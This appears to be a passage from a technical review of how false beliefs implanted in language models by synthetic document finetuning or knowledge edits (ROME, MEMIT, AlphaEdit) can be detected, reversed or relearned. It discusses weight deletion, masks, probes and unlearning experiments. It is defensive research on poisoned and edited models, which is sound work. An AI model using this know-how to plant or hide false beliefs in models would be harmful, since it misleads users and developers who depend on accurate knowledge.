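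A trace like this would be poor evidence that a false belief had survived correction. It may only reflect training on documents about cakes, and correction adds thousands more of them, so the trace could grow stronger even as the model learned the right temperature. A more useful comparison would give the same correction to a control model that had never trained on the false documents, then subtract its activations from those of the corrected misled model. Both models would have trained on the same accurate documents. If the control had earlier trained on equally synthetic but accurate cake documents, much of the remaining difference should come from the false content.

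Mixing unrelated text into the SDF training removed most of the trace, but sometimes made the model learn the intended claim less well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) omits the web text and document marker of the standard SDF recipe because the implanted beliefs had often failed to appear in practical tasks. It cites earlier work which found that these omissions make a belief slightly easier to flag as implanted when researchers question the model about it. Two models with the same false belief could therefore differ in how visible the training is, so researchers would need to use the same recipe throughout a study of correction.

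### A direct test for what remains

The most direct test would compare four models: the original, the model with the implanted belief, that same model after correction, and a control given only the corrective training. Researchers would train a probe on unrelated facts, so that it could not simply learn to distinguish the two oven temperatures, and then apply it to all four models.

A raw probe score could mislead, since false training may weaken the distinction between truth and falsehood throughout the model. Dividing by each model's own score on unrelated facts would allow for this. If *w* is the probe's direction and *a* a model's activation at the end of a statement, the score would be

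$$t = \frac{w \cdot a(\text{350°F}) - w \cdot a(\text{450°F})}{w \cdot \mu_{\text{true}} - w \cdot \mu_{\text{false}}},$$

where the two values of μ are that model's average activations on unrelated true and false statements. A score near 1 means that the model distinguishes the temperatures as clearly as it distinguishes ordinary truths from falsehoods. A score near −1 means that it does so just as clearly but the wrong way round, and 0 means that it hardly distinguishes them at all. The probe would also have to classify new unrelated facts accurately in all four models, since a probe that had stopped working could give any result.

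Suppose the original model scored 1.0, the implanted model −0.8 and the corrected model 0.6. If the corrected control scored 1.0, the corrected model's shortfall of 0.4 would be a remaining effect of the false training. If the control also scored 0.6, the corrective documents would be the more likely cause.

Even a real remaining effect of the false training could mean either that 450°F still scored as partly true or that 350°F scored as less true than before. Adding a statement with a wrong temperature that the model was never taught, such as 550°F, would help distinguish these. If 450°F scored closer to true than 550°F by a wider margin in the corrected model than in the control, then part of the false belief would have survived the correction.

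To test whether the false temperature still enters a calculation, researchers could apply the logit lens while the model estimates a bakery's maintenance budget, and check whether "450" becomes more likely before the model has written any temperature. A probe applied to finished statements can't show this. If "450" did become more likely, they could remove the direction responsible from the activations and see whether the estimate changed. A developer would have much less reason to care about a trace that a probe can find but that doesn't affect any answers.

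The choice of claims would affect what the test could detect. Slocum and colleagues' stricter probe could not distinguish false reports of events after the cutoff from real knowledge even before any correction, so failing to detect such a claim afterwards would be little evidence that the correction had removed it. Egregious claims pose a different problem, because the model may never have represented them as fully true. Subtle technical falsehoods, such as the claim about Roman concrete and methane, would be a better place to start, because the standard probe mostly classifies them as true after SDF and the stricter probe can still distinguish them from real knowledge.

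## Undoing knowledge edits in the weights

Researchers can often reverse a knowledge edit without training the model on the true fact. An edit can stand out so clearly in a weight matrix that deleting the matrix's most prominent part restores the old answer. These results don't directly apply to SDF, which implants a much deeper belief than an edit does, but they show how reversal can work when researchers know exactly which weights changed.

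### How one edit changes a matrix

In the associative memory described earlier, a weight matrix *W* turns a subject's key vector *k* into a value vector for the answer. In a real model, the key is the input to a feed-forward matrix at the last token of the subject's name. To change the answer, an editor chooses a new value *v*\* and looks for a matrix that maps *k* to it. The smallest change that does this is

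$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}.$$

Multiplying the edited matrix by *k* gives *v*\*. For a key perpendicular to *k*, the added term contributes nothing, so facts with such keys keep their old values. The added term is a column vector times a row vector, so it is a rank-one matrix, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. ROME, a widely used editing method, also makes a rank-one change to one feed-forward matrix in the middle of the network, with a more elaborate choice of the two vectors.

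The invented matrix below stores three capitals. Each column shows how much the matrix adds to the score of each answer, and the arrows mark an edit that changes the stored capital of France to Berlin.

| | France | Italy | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 → 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rome | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tokyo | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Berlin | 0 → 8 | 0 | 0 |

The edit gives Berlin a score of 8 because other layers may still support Paris, and Berlin's score has to outweigh that support. Real edits are oversized in the same way. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that ROME made the edited layer's contribution to the answer 35 times larger than normal in GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

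A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits any matrix into rank-one pieces:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, a_i b_i^{\top},$$

where the *a* vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and so are the *b* vectors. The numbers σ, called singular values, give the size of each piece, from largest to smallest. Before the edit, the example matrix has singular values of 1, 1 and 1. Afterwards they are 8, 1 and 1, and the largest piece is the link between France and Berlin. Someone who deletes that piece removes the edit without knowing the true capital, or even which country the edit concerned. Rome and Tokyo are unaffected.

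However, the deletion leaves the France column empty, so this matrix no longer supports Paris either. The model returns to Paris only if other layers still favour it. Removing an edit should therefore be easier than restoring the old answer. In a real matrix, some of the old support may survive, because the subject's key overlaps only partly with the deleted piece.

### Deleting the largest pieces

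Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, tested this on real models. They assumed a defender has only the edited model, without the original weights or any information about the edit. They made 310 ROME edits, one at a time, using CounterFact, a dataset of invented replacements for real facts. They then deleted between 1 and 15 of the largest pieces from the edited matrix and checked whether the model's next token matched the original model's. The table gives the best result for each model.

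| Model | Pieces deleted | Original answer returned | Edited answer remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

Deletion removed the edited answer more often than it restored the original one. In GPT-J, about 18% of the answers after deletion matched neither. The models also differed in how closely the largest piece matched the edit. In GPT2-XL, it pointed in almost the same direction as the edit (a cosine similarity of 0.98), and deleting it alone restored 87% of the original answers. In Llama 3, the similarity was 0.20, and deleting that piece alone restored only 5%.

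Choosing the best number of deletions requires the original model's answers, which a defender wouldn't have. This hardly matters for GPT2-XL, where deleting any number of pieces from 3 to 15 restored at least 90% of those answers. It matters more for edits made by other methods. MEMIT spreads an edit over several layers, and deletion restored at most 55% of the original answers in Qwen2.5-7B and 75% in Mistral-7B. AlphaEdit is designed to leave other knowledge undisturbed, which also makes its edits less prominent. To reverse them, Youssef and colleagues had to delete 475 pieces per matrix in GPT2-XL (restoring 81%) and 2,162 in Llama 3 (restoring 64%), more than half of the pieces in each Llama matrix. They found no loss on six language tests after deleting 15 pieces from Llama 3, but deleting thousands changes the model far more.

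Reversing an edit restores the model's earlier answer, whether or not it was true. The original GPT2-XL continued a sentence about the country of National Highway 45 with "Georgia", but after the answer was edited to "Venezuela" and the edit was reversed, it wrote "Mexico". The method would not help a developer whose model learned a falsehood during its original training.

A second method from the same study, EditScope, identifies the edited answer from the weights. The researchers made 600 edits, inserted each edited matrix into the model, and gave the model the same five meaningless input tokens each time. They trained the other weights of a single layer until the model output the answer encoded in the inserted matrix. On new ROME edits, the method identified the edited answer in 99% of cases for GPT2-XL and 91% for Qwen2.5-7B. For kinds of fact absent from the training, accuracy was 99%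 and 87%. On AlphaEdit edits, accuracy was below 3%.

Knowing the edited answer considerably narrows the search for the edited fact, but it doesn't identify the subject. To produce suitable training examples, the developer has to know roughly how the attacker made the edit.

### Reversing some edits and keeping others

Deleting the largest pieces of a matrix removes every edit in it, including useful ones. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, made 100 edits in a model and tried to reverse one or 50 of them while keeping the rest. Their method needs a list of the facts to reverse, given as subjects and relations ("the capital of France"), but it doesn't need the true answers.

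The method shrinks individual entries within the largest pieces instead of deleting the pieces whole. It assigns each entry of the vectors *a* and *b* a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the entry, and trains the gates on questions about the listed facts. The training target comes from a reference model, the edited model with its largest pieces deleted. A penalty discourages changes at every token except the last token of the subject, where the edit acts. The method then scales the vectors back to their former lengths, which proved important for keeping the other edits.

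For comparison, the researchers also used AlphaEdit to edit the listed facts back, pushing the model's answers towards those of the same reference model. The table shows the results of reversing 50 of 100 ROME edits on CounterFact and on ZsRE, a set of factual questions. All figures are percentages of next tokens that matched.

| Model and dataset | Reversed facts that match the original model (gates / editing back) | Other edits left unchanged (gates / editing back) |
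|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, CounterFact | 96 / 85 | 74 / 85 |
| Mistral-7B, CounterFact | 84 / 81 | 90 / 94 |
| Llama 3 8B, CounterFact | 76 / 76 | 84 / 91 |
| GPT2-XL, ZsRE | 97 / 99 | 77 / 47 |
| Mistral-7B, ZsRE | 95 / 97 | 93 / 77 |
| Llama 3 8B, ZsRE | 73 / 61 | 87 / 86 |

Deleting the largest pieces would have left only 4% to 37% of the other edits unchanged, so the gates are an improvement. They also worked better when the researchers reversed a single edit. But they failed on edits that spread over several layers in Llama 3. When the researchers tried to reverse 50 MEMIT or AlphaEdit edits on ZsRE, only 41% to 47% of those facts matched the original model, and about half of the other edits changed.

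Some of the successes are also smaller than they look, because the questions were paraphrases of those used for editing, and edits often fail to carry over to paraphrases. Before any reversal, GPT2-XL with MEMIT edits gave its original answer to 47% of the CounterFact questions. The gates raised this to 82%, so they changed roughly a third of the answers.

The method can also reverse only the facts on its list, so a developer would first have to detect which facts were edited. Jiang and colleagues did not test how detection errors would affect the result.

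### Editing a fact back

Editing a fact and then editing it back is the closest knowledge editing comes to corrective training. In the simple memory above, a second edit that uses the same key and restores the original value should subtract exactly what the first edit added, returning the matrix to *W*.

It works less well when the second edit uses a different wording and therefore a slightly different key. Suppose both keys have length 1 and overlap by *c*, and the second edit restores the original output for the new wording. Writing *d* for the change that the first edit made to the answer, the output for the old wording is then

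$$W''k = Wk + (1 - c^2)\,d.$$

When the overlap is 0.9, 19% of the edit remains on the old wording. In the example, Berlin still scores higher than Paris, 1.5 to 0.8. When the overlap is 0.95, Paris is slightly ahead, 0.9 to 0.8. An exaggerated edit can survive a nearly complete correction because a small fraction of it can outweigh an ordinary fact.

Jiang and colleagues had a similar problem with their gates, which they trained on paraphrases. To make the reversal carry over to the wording used for the original edit, they added small random changes to the keys during training. Without these changes, the output probabilities of Mistral-7B and Llama 3 for the original wording were about two to three times as far from the original model's, measured by KL divergence.

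In most cases in the table above, editing back restored the chosen facts about as well as the gates did. On CounterFact it preserved the other edits better than the gates, but on ZsRE it damaged more than half of them in GPT2-XL. The researchers attribute the damage to the accumulation of edits, especially where several facts share a subject. The formula for a single edit would predict this, since facts about the same subject have similar keys. Corrective training could also damage other useful facts that a developer's model has learned about the corrected subject.

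When Jiang and colleagues edited a model back, their target was the reference model's next-token probabilities, which only approximate the model's outputs before the edit. In corrective training, a developer instead states the truth outright in many contexts, for example in documents about baking at 350°F. This should make the target more reliable and cover more keys, though it also changes far more of the model.

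### Whether the old fact survives the edit

In the simple memory, an edit would remove Paris from the edited matrix, but the old answers came back in most of these experiments. Holmov and colleagues conclude that edits suppress the old fact instead of overwriting it. To find a set of weights that every edit depends on, they trained a single mask, shared by all edits, that sets some of the edited layer's weights to zero. They trained it on 3,000 edited facts and tested it on 1,700 others from the same ten relations, such as a person's profession or a company's headquarters.

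A mask that zeroed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the layer's weights made the original answer more probable than the edited one for 68% to 82% of the new facts, across three models and two editing methods (ROME and MEMIT). Without the mask, the figure for the edited models was between 0% and 7%. The mask was not trained on these facts, so it couldn't have stored their answers individually.

Holmov and colleagues also traced which parts of the model contribute to the edited answer. An edit makes the edited layer produce an unusually strong signal, which later attention layers copy to the end of the prompt. Later feed-forward layers contribute to the original and edited answers in broadly similar ways. The mask removed the excess attention and hardly changed the feed-forward contributions. Applying the mask during editing reduced the success rate of new edits from 98% to 38%, which suggests that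 most ROME edits depend on the masked weights.

The comparison with 0–7% makes the result look stronger than it is. If a mask destroyed the edit and left the model with no knowledge of either answer, the original answer would still be the more likely of the two about half the time by chance. A stricter measure is whether the model's top next token matches the original model's. It did for 60% to 78% of new facts.

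After an edit is reversed, a model's output can match the original model's even if the fact hasn't returned, because many CounterFact prompts allow a continuation that doesn't state the fact. In the study by Youssef and colleagues, one edit changed Bruce Fairbairn's place of death to London. The original Qwen2.5-7B continued "Bruce Fairbairn passed away at" with "the age of", and so did the model with the edit reversed. This match counts as a success, although it doesn't show whether the model knows where he died.

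In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) recovered pre-edit answers without changing the weights. Their method, MEMENTO, places 16 trained vectors in front of the question. The researchers trained these vectors on 1,000 edited facts, using the true answers and the original model's outputs, and tested them on 1,000 others. They tested three models and five editing methods. On average, the edited model's top next token matched the original model's for 80.07% of the new facts, compared with 73% for the shared mask of Holmov and colleagues. An ordinary text prompt recovered 49%. Vectors trained on one editing method also worked well on the others.

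| Study | Change to the edited model | What counts as recovery | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youssef and colleagues | largest pieces deleted (ROME edits) | same next token as the original model | 63–94.5% | at most 1% before deletion |
| Holmov and colleagues | one shared mask | original answer more probable than the edited one | 68–82% | 0–7% without the mask |
| Baser and colleagues | 16 vectors before the prompt | same next token as the original model | 80.07% | 73% with the shared mask |

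The vectors also raised the share of correct answers in unedited models from 35.8% to 55.1%, as judged by another language model. They apparently make a model more likely to state facts that it would otherwise leave out. Some of the recovery in edited models may come from this general effect. If a true answer becomes more probable than it was before the edit, the vectors have done more than restore it.

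It is better to compare the edited and original models with the same vectors applied to both, as Baser and colleagues did for the models' internal states. Without the vectors, the last-layer states of the two models had a cosine similarity of 0.66 to 0.80 at the end of the prompt. With them, it was about 0.99, so the edit made almost no difference to those states. The vectors also shrank the edit's direct contribution by 64% to 87%. But they shrank it about as much for facts that didn't come back, so weakening the edit is not always enough to restore a fact.

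A failure to recover an answer doesn't prove that the fact is gone, either. In *How to Make LLMs Forget*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied false facts supplied in the prompt. These leave the weights unchanged, so whatever the model knew is certainly still there. The researchers trained special tokens that make a model ignore the false context, and their best results recovered a little over 80% of the original answers. The experiments are not closely matched, but recovering 80% of edited facts is about what one might expect even if the edits had erased nothing.

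The evidence makes it likely that much of the old knowledge remains somewhere in the model after an edit. It is weaker evidence that the edited matrix itself retains that knowledge, since other layers could supply the answer once the edit no longer overrides them.

### Why an SDF belief should be harder to reverse

An SDF update lacks the features that make a ROME edit easy to find. The standard recipe allows up to 64 independent directions of change in each matrix it adapts, compared with one for ROME. No single direction has to be large if they all make the same answer more likely. The varied documents also tie the belief to many keys. In knowledge edits, spreading the change out or making it less prominent raised the number of deleted pieces in Llama 3 from 15 to more than 2,000. Reversing an SDF belief from the finished weights alone should therefore be harder still, although this is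 an inference from results on edits.

There is also less reason to expect that a single mechanism sustains an SDF belief. Holmov and colleagues argue that edits fail to affect related facts because they only suppress the old fact. SDF beliefs do affect related tasks, so the training has probably changed more than which answer the model finally gives. A mask or a set of vectors trained on other SDF beliefs might still restore some true answers. Either would need testing on indirect tasks as well as direct questions.

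A developer who kept a copy of the LoRA matrices can undo the edit even after merging them into the weights. Subtracting their scaled product, *sBA*, recovers the original weights *W*, apart from small rounding errors. The developer can do this without true documents and without searching for the falsehood. The model returns to its earlier state of knowledge, including its ignorance of events after the training cutoff.

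Later training complicates the subtraction. If it changed the weights by a further amount *D*, subtracting the adapter leaves *W* + *D*, and *D* may contain some of the false belief. For instance, a developer might have merged the adapter for the cake belief and then trained the model on recipes it had written. That training would have taught it 450°F again. Subtracting the adapter wouldn't undo this, so the developer would still need corrective training to remove what remained of the belief.

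The order of subtracting the adapter and training on the correction could also matter. In the earlier two-answer calculation, false training moved the margin from +6 to −6, and correction moved it back to +6. If the effects added up, subtracting the adapter after the correction would raise the margin to +18 and might make the model answer 350°F even where another temperature is right. Subtracting first and then testing the model would show how much correction it still needs.

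A developer who has lost the adapter may still be able to get the original weights, since models such as Llama 3.3 70B are public. The difference between the two sets of weights is then *sBA* + *D*. The largest pieces of this difference would be a more promising place to look for the belief than those of the full matrix, because the original model's structure no longer hides them. Palit and colleagues recovered hidden facts in OLMo 2 by deleting the largest piece of such a difference. But *D* also has large pieces, and deleting them would remove some of the useful things the model had learned. The developer would have to test which deletions change the answers about cakes and which damage the model's other abilities.

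## Relearning after unlearning

A model that has stopped giving an answer may start again after a little further training. Researchers have studied this mostly after unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge from a model without retraining it from scratch. In many of their experiments the knowledge came back quickly, sometimes after training on text that didn't contain it. This may help a developer who wants to restore the truth after false training. But a corrected falsehood might return just as easily, and nobody seems to have published a test of that.

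### The untrained remainder

If a developer unlearns 200 facts and someone then fine-tunes the model on the same 200, the model may answer correctly because it kept the facts all along or because it learned them again. In the relearning test, researchers instead fine-tune the unlearned model briefly on part of the removed material, or on related text, and then test it on the rest. If the training text couldn't have taught the model the answers it gets right, the model must have either recovered them from what its weights still stored or guessed.

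Hu, Fu and colleagues ran an early version of this test in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024). They used invented authors, whose book titles a model could hardly guess. Before unlearning, a small model could name *Le Petit Sultan* as a book by one of these authors. After unlearning, it answered "Tensor Law". The researchers then trained it on questions and answers that mentioned only a different book by the same author, and it named *Le Petit Sultan* again.

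Hu and colleagues' other experiment is closer to an implanted belief, because the unlearning trained the model to produce wrong words. They trained Llama-2-7b on the Harry Potter novels and then on the same text with substitute words as the training targets. The model then answered "Emily" when asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves. After further training on passages from which they had removed every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger", it answered "Hermione Granger". Training on accurate text about the surrounding story had replaced the false answer, even though that text never named Hermione. But the substitute words didn't form a consistent false story, so the false answer had much less support than an SDF belief would have.

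In both experiments, the removed words returned in more than 70% of cases after light unlearning and less often after longer unlearning. In the experiment with invented authors, they also returned less often once relearning passed about 40 steps, so a single test late in relearning could have missed a recovery.

### Reversible and irreversible loss

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, studied when unlearning can be reversed. They made Yi-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, unlearn abstracts of research papers and computer code in 100 successive rounds. They used gradient ascent, which changes the weights to make the chosen text less probable. Accuracy on that text fell from 78.90% to 0. It stayed at 0.03% or less when they tried paraphrased prompts, a jailbreak prompt (one written to get around a model's safeguards) and five worked examples. But a short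 round of training on the unlearned text brought accuracy back to 78.21%.

That last figure alone doesn't show whether the model recovered old knowledge or learned it afresh, because the model trained on the same text used in the test. In several other runs it ended up more accurate than before unlearning (83.8% in the best case, against 78.9%). Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning can improve a model's representations, but extra training on the test text would explain the gain more simply.

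Comparing different kinds of relearning text is more informative. The table shows accuracy on the unlearned text after training on different amounts of each kind, with each amount given as a fraction of the unlearned set's size.

| Amount of relearning text | Unlearned text | Text the model was meant to keep | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
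| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Training on a tenth of the unlearned text restored most of the accuracy, so the model must have retained some of the rest. Training on unrelated text also restored much of the accuracy, but it took larger amounts.

Much of the rise in accuracy from zero may be the return of ordinary language ability. Accuracy on abstracts and code presumably means the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly, and a model that had never seen these texts would still predict many tokens from its general knowledge of English and programming. The unlearning had also badly damaged the model's performance on text that it was meant to leave unaffected. A control model trained on everything except the unlearned texts would show how much of the 78% depended on having seen them.

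Xu and colleagues sort losses of knowledge by whether relearning restores what was removed and whether unlearning also ruined knowledge the model should have kept. Three gradient ascent runs that differ only in learning rate show the boundary between reversible and irreversible loss.

| Learning rate | Accuracy on unlearned text (after unlearning → after relearning) | Accuracy on kept text (same stages) | Mean PCA distance (same stages) |
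|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.8% → 80.8% | 14.4% → 65.2% | 9.6 → 2.1 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1% → 80.0% | 6.2% → 65.0% | 11.5 → 1.4 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 1.8% | 133 → 105 |

The last column measures how far the model's internal activations have moved. At each layer, the researchers find the two directions along which the original model's activations vary most. They then take the average position *p* of the activations in that plane, before and after training, and average the distance between the two over all *L* layers:

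$$D = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\left\lVert p_i^{\text{after}} - p_i^{\text{before}}\right\rVert.$$

All three models had lost most of their accuracy by the end of unlearning, but only the one whose activations had moved very far failed to recover. For a given model and method, a large shift in activations can therefore be an early sign that the loss is permanent.

This distance doesn't give a threshold that applies across models. Qwen3-14B recovered from 48.4% to 77.0% after a shift of 40. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, unlearned by another method, had shifted by only 1.3 but recovered less, from 20.6% to 43.6%. To use this distance on a corrected model, researchers would have to compare the model with a control built from the same base model.

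### The form of the text matters

Xu and colleagues' comparison suggests that text closer to the removed knowledge restores it faster. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, BLUR, that grades relearning text by how close its topic is to the removed knowledge. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, the closest text described Harry, the next was about wizards and magic in general, and the most distant was *Lorem ipsum*, meaningless Latin filler text.

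Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found a flaw in the evidence that relearning depended on the text's topic. The sets of text differed in size, so one pass through each gave the model different amounts of training. When they trained on every set for the same number of steps and recorded the best result during training, most of the advantage of the closer topics disappeared. For Harry Potter, even the filler text worked about as well as the rest.

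They then tested sentence form against topic directly. A model had learned about 200 invented authors and unlearned ten of them, and the test asked for those ten authors' full names. One relearning set contained other questions about the same ten people, such as where they were born. The other asked for full names in the same form of words, but of different authors. Yoon and colleagues measured the similarity of two sentences by the number of single-character changes *d* needed to turn one into the other:

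$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}.$$

The questions about other authors' names scored 0.45 on average against the test questions, and the questions about the same people scored 0.23. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the questions about other authors' names restored the unlearned names within a few updates, while training on the questions about the same people restored none of them, however long it continued.

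Perhaps the unlearning had mainly taught the model not to answer questions of the form "What is the full name of …?", and a little practice with other names undid that. If so, the ten names returned together because the same learned behavior had suppressed them all. Similarly, Palit and colleagues recovered hidden facts by removing a single shared direction of change.

Corrective training could create the same weakness. Correcting the model with short, uniform sentences might suppress the falsehood mainly in sentences of that form, and later training on text in that form could then bring it back. Varied corrective documents should reduce this risk, which is another reason to prefer them.

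### Methods that claim to resist relearning

Yoon and colleagues propose a similar remedy for unlearning. They paraphrase the material into many sentence forms before the model unlearns it, and report that this consistently suppresses relearning and speeds up the unlearning.

Xu and colleagues found one unlearning method whose effects looked nearly permanent. It combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the text to be kept, and uses a technique called WAGLE to change only the weights that most influence the result. In one run, accuracy on the unlearned text fell from 78.9% to 37.8%, and then training on text the model was meant to keep raised it only to 46.9%. In another, accuracy fell to 27.8%, and training on unrelated text raised it to 31.5%. Accuracy also recovered little in similar runs on two other models.

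The researchers are right to hedge with "seemingly irreversible", because these tests used only kept or unrelated text. They did not try the unlearned text, a tenth of which had been by far the most efficient way to revive the other Yi-6B model. The method also lowered the model's accuracy by about 10 to 14 points on the text it was meant to keep.

Newer methods can be stable under repeated use without being hard to reverse. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) reports a method that stayed stable through four successive rounds of unlearning on news articles, while the strongest competitor collapsed. This result doesn't show that the method resists relearning. BLADE also puts all of its changes in a LoRA adapter, so anyone who has the adapter as a separate file can undo the unlearning by detaching it.

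### Savings

A learner may pick up a forgotten fact faster the second time, even if the fact doesn't return by itself. Psychologists call this saved effort "savings", an idea that goes back to Hermann Ebbinghaus's memory research of 1885. Measuring savings is a way to detect a trace of earlier learning that no test of current answers would reveal.

Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, measured relearning savings for single facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The 576 facts were invented, so the model couldn't already know them. One was that the element of something called Myrorak is zoridium. Each fact had one of three histories: the model had learned it correctly, learned a wrong answer (such as queltrium), or seen both words (such as "Myrorak" and "zoridium") but never together. The third history controls for familiarity with the words.

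All the models then trained on about 3,000 new facts, which made them partly forget the old ones. From a checkpoint early in that training, Zhou taught them each true fact again and tracked how its log-odds *L* rose. If *p* is the probability of the right answer among the eight valid ones, then *L* = log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. Savings are the difference in gains between two histories,

$$s = \left[L_{\text{learned}}(u) - L_{\text{learned}}(0)\right] - \left[L_{\text{control}}(u) - L_{\text{control}}(0)\right],$$

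averaged over *u* = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates. Subtracting each history's own starting level matters because the models still slightly preferred the facts they had learned before.

Facts that a model had once learned gained an extra 0.18 natural-log units on average, and the advantage appeared in all three training runs. A fact the model had never seen took just under four updates to reach a probability of 90%, while one it had learned before took about 0.7 fewer updates, a reduction of 18%. Having learned the wrong answer gave no advantage and may have slowed learning by about 5%, but that estimate is uncertain.

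A model never knew the truth about events after its knowledge cutoff. If it has learned a false report of such an event, Zhou's results suggest that the false report would neither help nor much hinder learning the true one. The results also support the earlier expectation that a model is easier to correct if it once knew the truth, such as the right cake temperature.

An 18% saving is small compared with the unlearning results, in which a tenth of the text restored most of the accuracy. But the two are not directly comparable, because Zhou retrained each fact separately, so no fact could benefit from training on the others. Unlearning by gradient ascent seems to block many facts at once, and training on a few can unblock the rest. Zhou also tested only one small model, in which forgetting was never complete.

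### False documents as a form of unlearning

In 2025, researchers tested SDF as a form of unlearning by using it to replace hazardous knowledge with plausible falsehoods. The models almost always gave the false information, even under jailbreak prompts, and their other abilities didn't get worse.

If training an unlearned model on accurate documents brings the truth back, the unlearning has failed. In the cake model, the same result from the same training would be a successful correction, because the goal there is to restore the truth.

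| Situation | Oldest knowledge | What the later training contains | Success means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relearning after ordinary unlearning | the removed knowledge | part of it, or other text | it stays away |
| Accurate documents after SDF used for unlearning | the hazardous truth | the truth | the falsehood stays |
| Correction of an implanted belief | the truth, if the model knew it | the truth | the truth returns |
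| Further training after a correction | the truth, if the model knew it | other text, or related falsehoods | the falsehood stays away |

Nobody seems to have published how quickly a model relearns the truth after unlearning it through SDF. The results on capitals suggest that someone with accurate documents could reverse the unlearning fairly easily, although SDF implants beliefs more deeply.

Researchers have suggested a demanding test that does not depend on the model's cooperation. The test is to teach a model 100 false facts, train it to tell the true version from the false one for 50 of them, and check whether it can then do so for the other 50. Success on the other 50 would show that the model still distinguished its implanted beliefs from the truth. The researcher who proposed the test predicted that existing SDF models would succeed.

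Preventing the model from ever learning the hazardous material may be safer. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models whose developers filtered such material out of the original training text. They also trained one filtered model on synthetic documents about biology, with errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice. However, they credit a different model with the best resistance to tampering, one that combines strong filtering with further safeguards added after training. A filtered model should have little hidden truth to recover, so accurate documents would have to teach it the hazardous material from the beginning.

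*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* points out that some unlearning benchmarks target knowledge from a model's original training, while others fine-tune new knowledge into the model and then remove it. An implanted belief is knowledge of the second kind, but the model usually learned the displaced truth in its original training, and that truth is connected to much else the model knows. This is one reason to expect the truth to come back more readily than the falsehood.

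### Unlearning the falsehood itself

A developer could also apply unlearning to the false belief. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui try something like this in *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs’ Reasoning*, but with errors that models already make. They identify the false beliefs a model uses in its reasoning, then suppress them by gradient ascent while strengthening true ones.

Removing a false belief also requires strengthening the true one. *RESTOR*, a framework for evaluating the unlearning of harmful or incorrect data, tests whether a model recovers the knowledge it had before training on that data. Some unlearning methods remove the data's influence without restoring this knowledge. After such unlearning, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F would stop recommending that temperature but might still not recommend 350°F.

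Gradient ascent can do one thing that corrective training does poorly. In the simplified model of scores used earlier, training on the truth lowers the false answer's score *z* in proportion to that answer's probability *p*, while gradient ascent on the falsehood lowers it in proportion to 1 − *p*:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = -\eta p \quad \text{(correction)}, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = -\eta(1-p) \quad \text{(gradient ascent)}.$$

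Once the probability of 450°F has fallen to 1%, training on true documents lowers its logit very slowly, and gradient ascent on the loss for 450°F lowers it 99 times as fast. A few steps of gradient ascent after the correction might therefore remove support for 450°F that the correction left.

However, gradient ascent never stops pushing, which helps explain how it can destroy a model. BLADE avoids this with a loss that reaches zero once the model is uncertain enough about the next token. Plain gradient ascent would need a similar stopping point, for instance when the model finds 450°F no more likely than a wrong temperature it was never taught. If training continued past that point, the model might start to avoid 450°F even for pizza.

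### Whether a corrected falsehood could return quickly

The evidence on relearning is indirect, because none of the experiments below retrained a corrected model on part of an implanted falsehood and tested whether it relearned the rest. Two models whose false beliefs about capitals had been corrected kept the correct answers after further training on unrelated text, so the falsehoods did not return on their own. But corrected models adopted the old false capital more readily than clean controls when told to use it. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* found that restoring a knowledge edit after contradicting it brought the edit only partly back, which gives little sign of fast relearning.

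A proper test would implant 20 unrelated false facts in a model by SDF, correct all of them, and then briefly train the model on ten of the false facts again. A control model that never had the facts implanted would receive the same correction and the same training on the ten. If the other ten false answers returned in the first model but not in the control, the correction had only suppressed them. The researchers would have to count those specific answers rather than all errors, since training on ten false facts could make either model less accurate overall.

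They could also test the falsehoods they do retrain, but should measure more than the number of updates each one takes to return. In the two-answer calculation, the misled model had a margin of 3.0 after 30 units of correction, and the control had 6.1. Training on the falsehood would bring the misled model to an even preference in about 4 units and the control in about 7. The misled model would relearn the falsehood faster because it started closer to an even preference, even with no hidden trace of the falsehood.

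Zhou's measure handles this better because it compares gains. In the same calculation, 4 units of false training would move the misled model's margin by 3.0 and the control's by 3.9, so the misled model's savings would be negative. Positive savings would be good evidence that the model had retained some of the falsehood in a way its margin didn't reflect.

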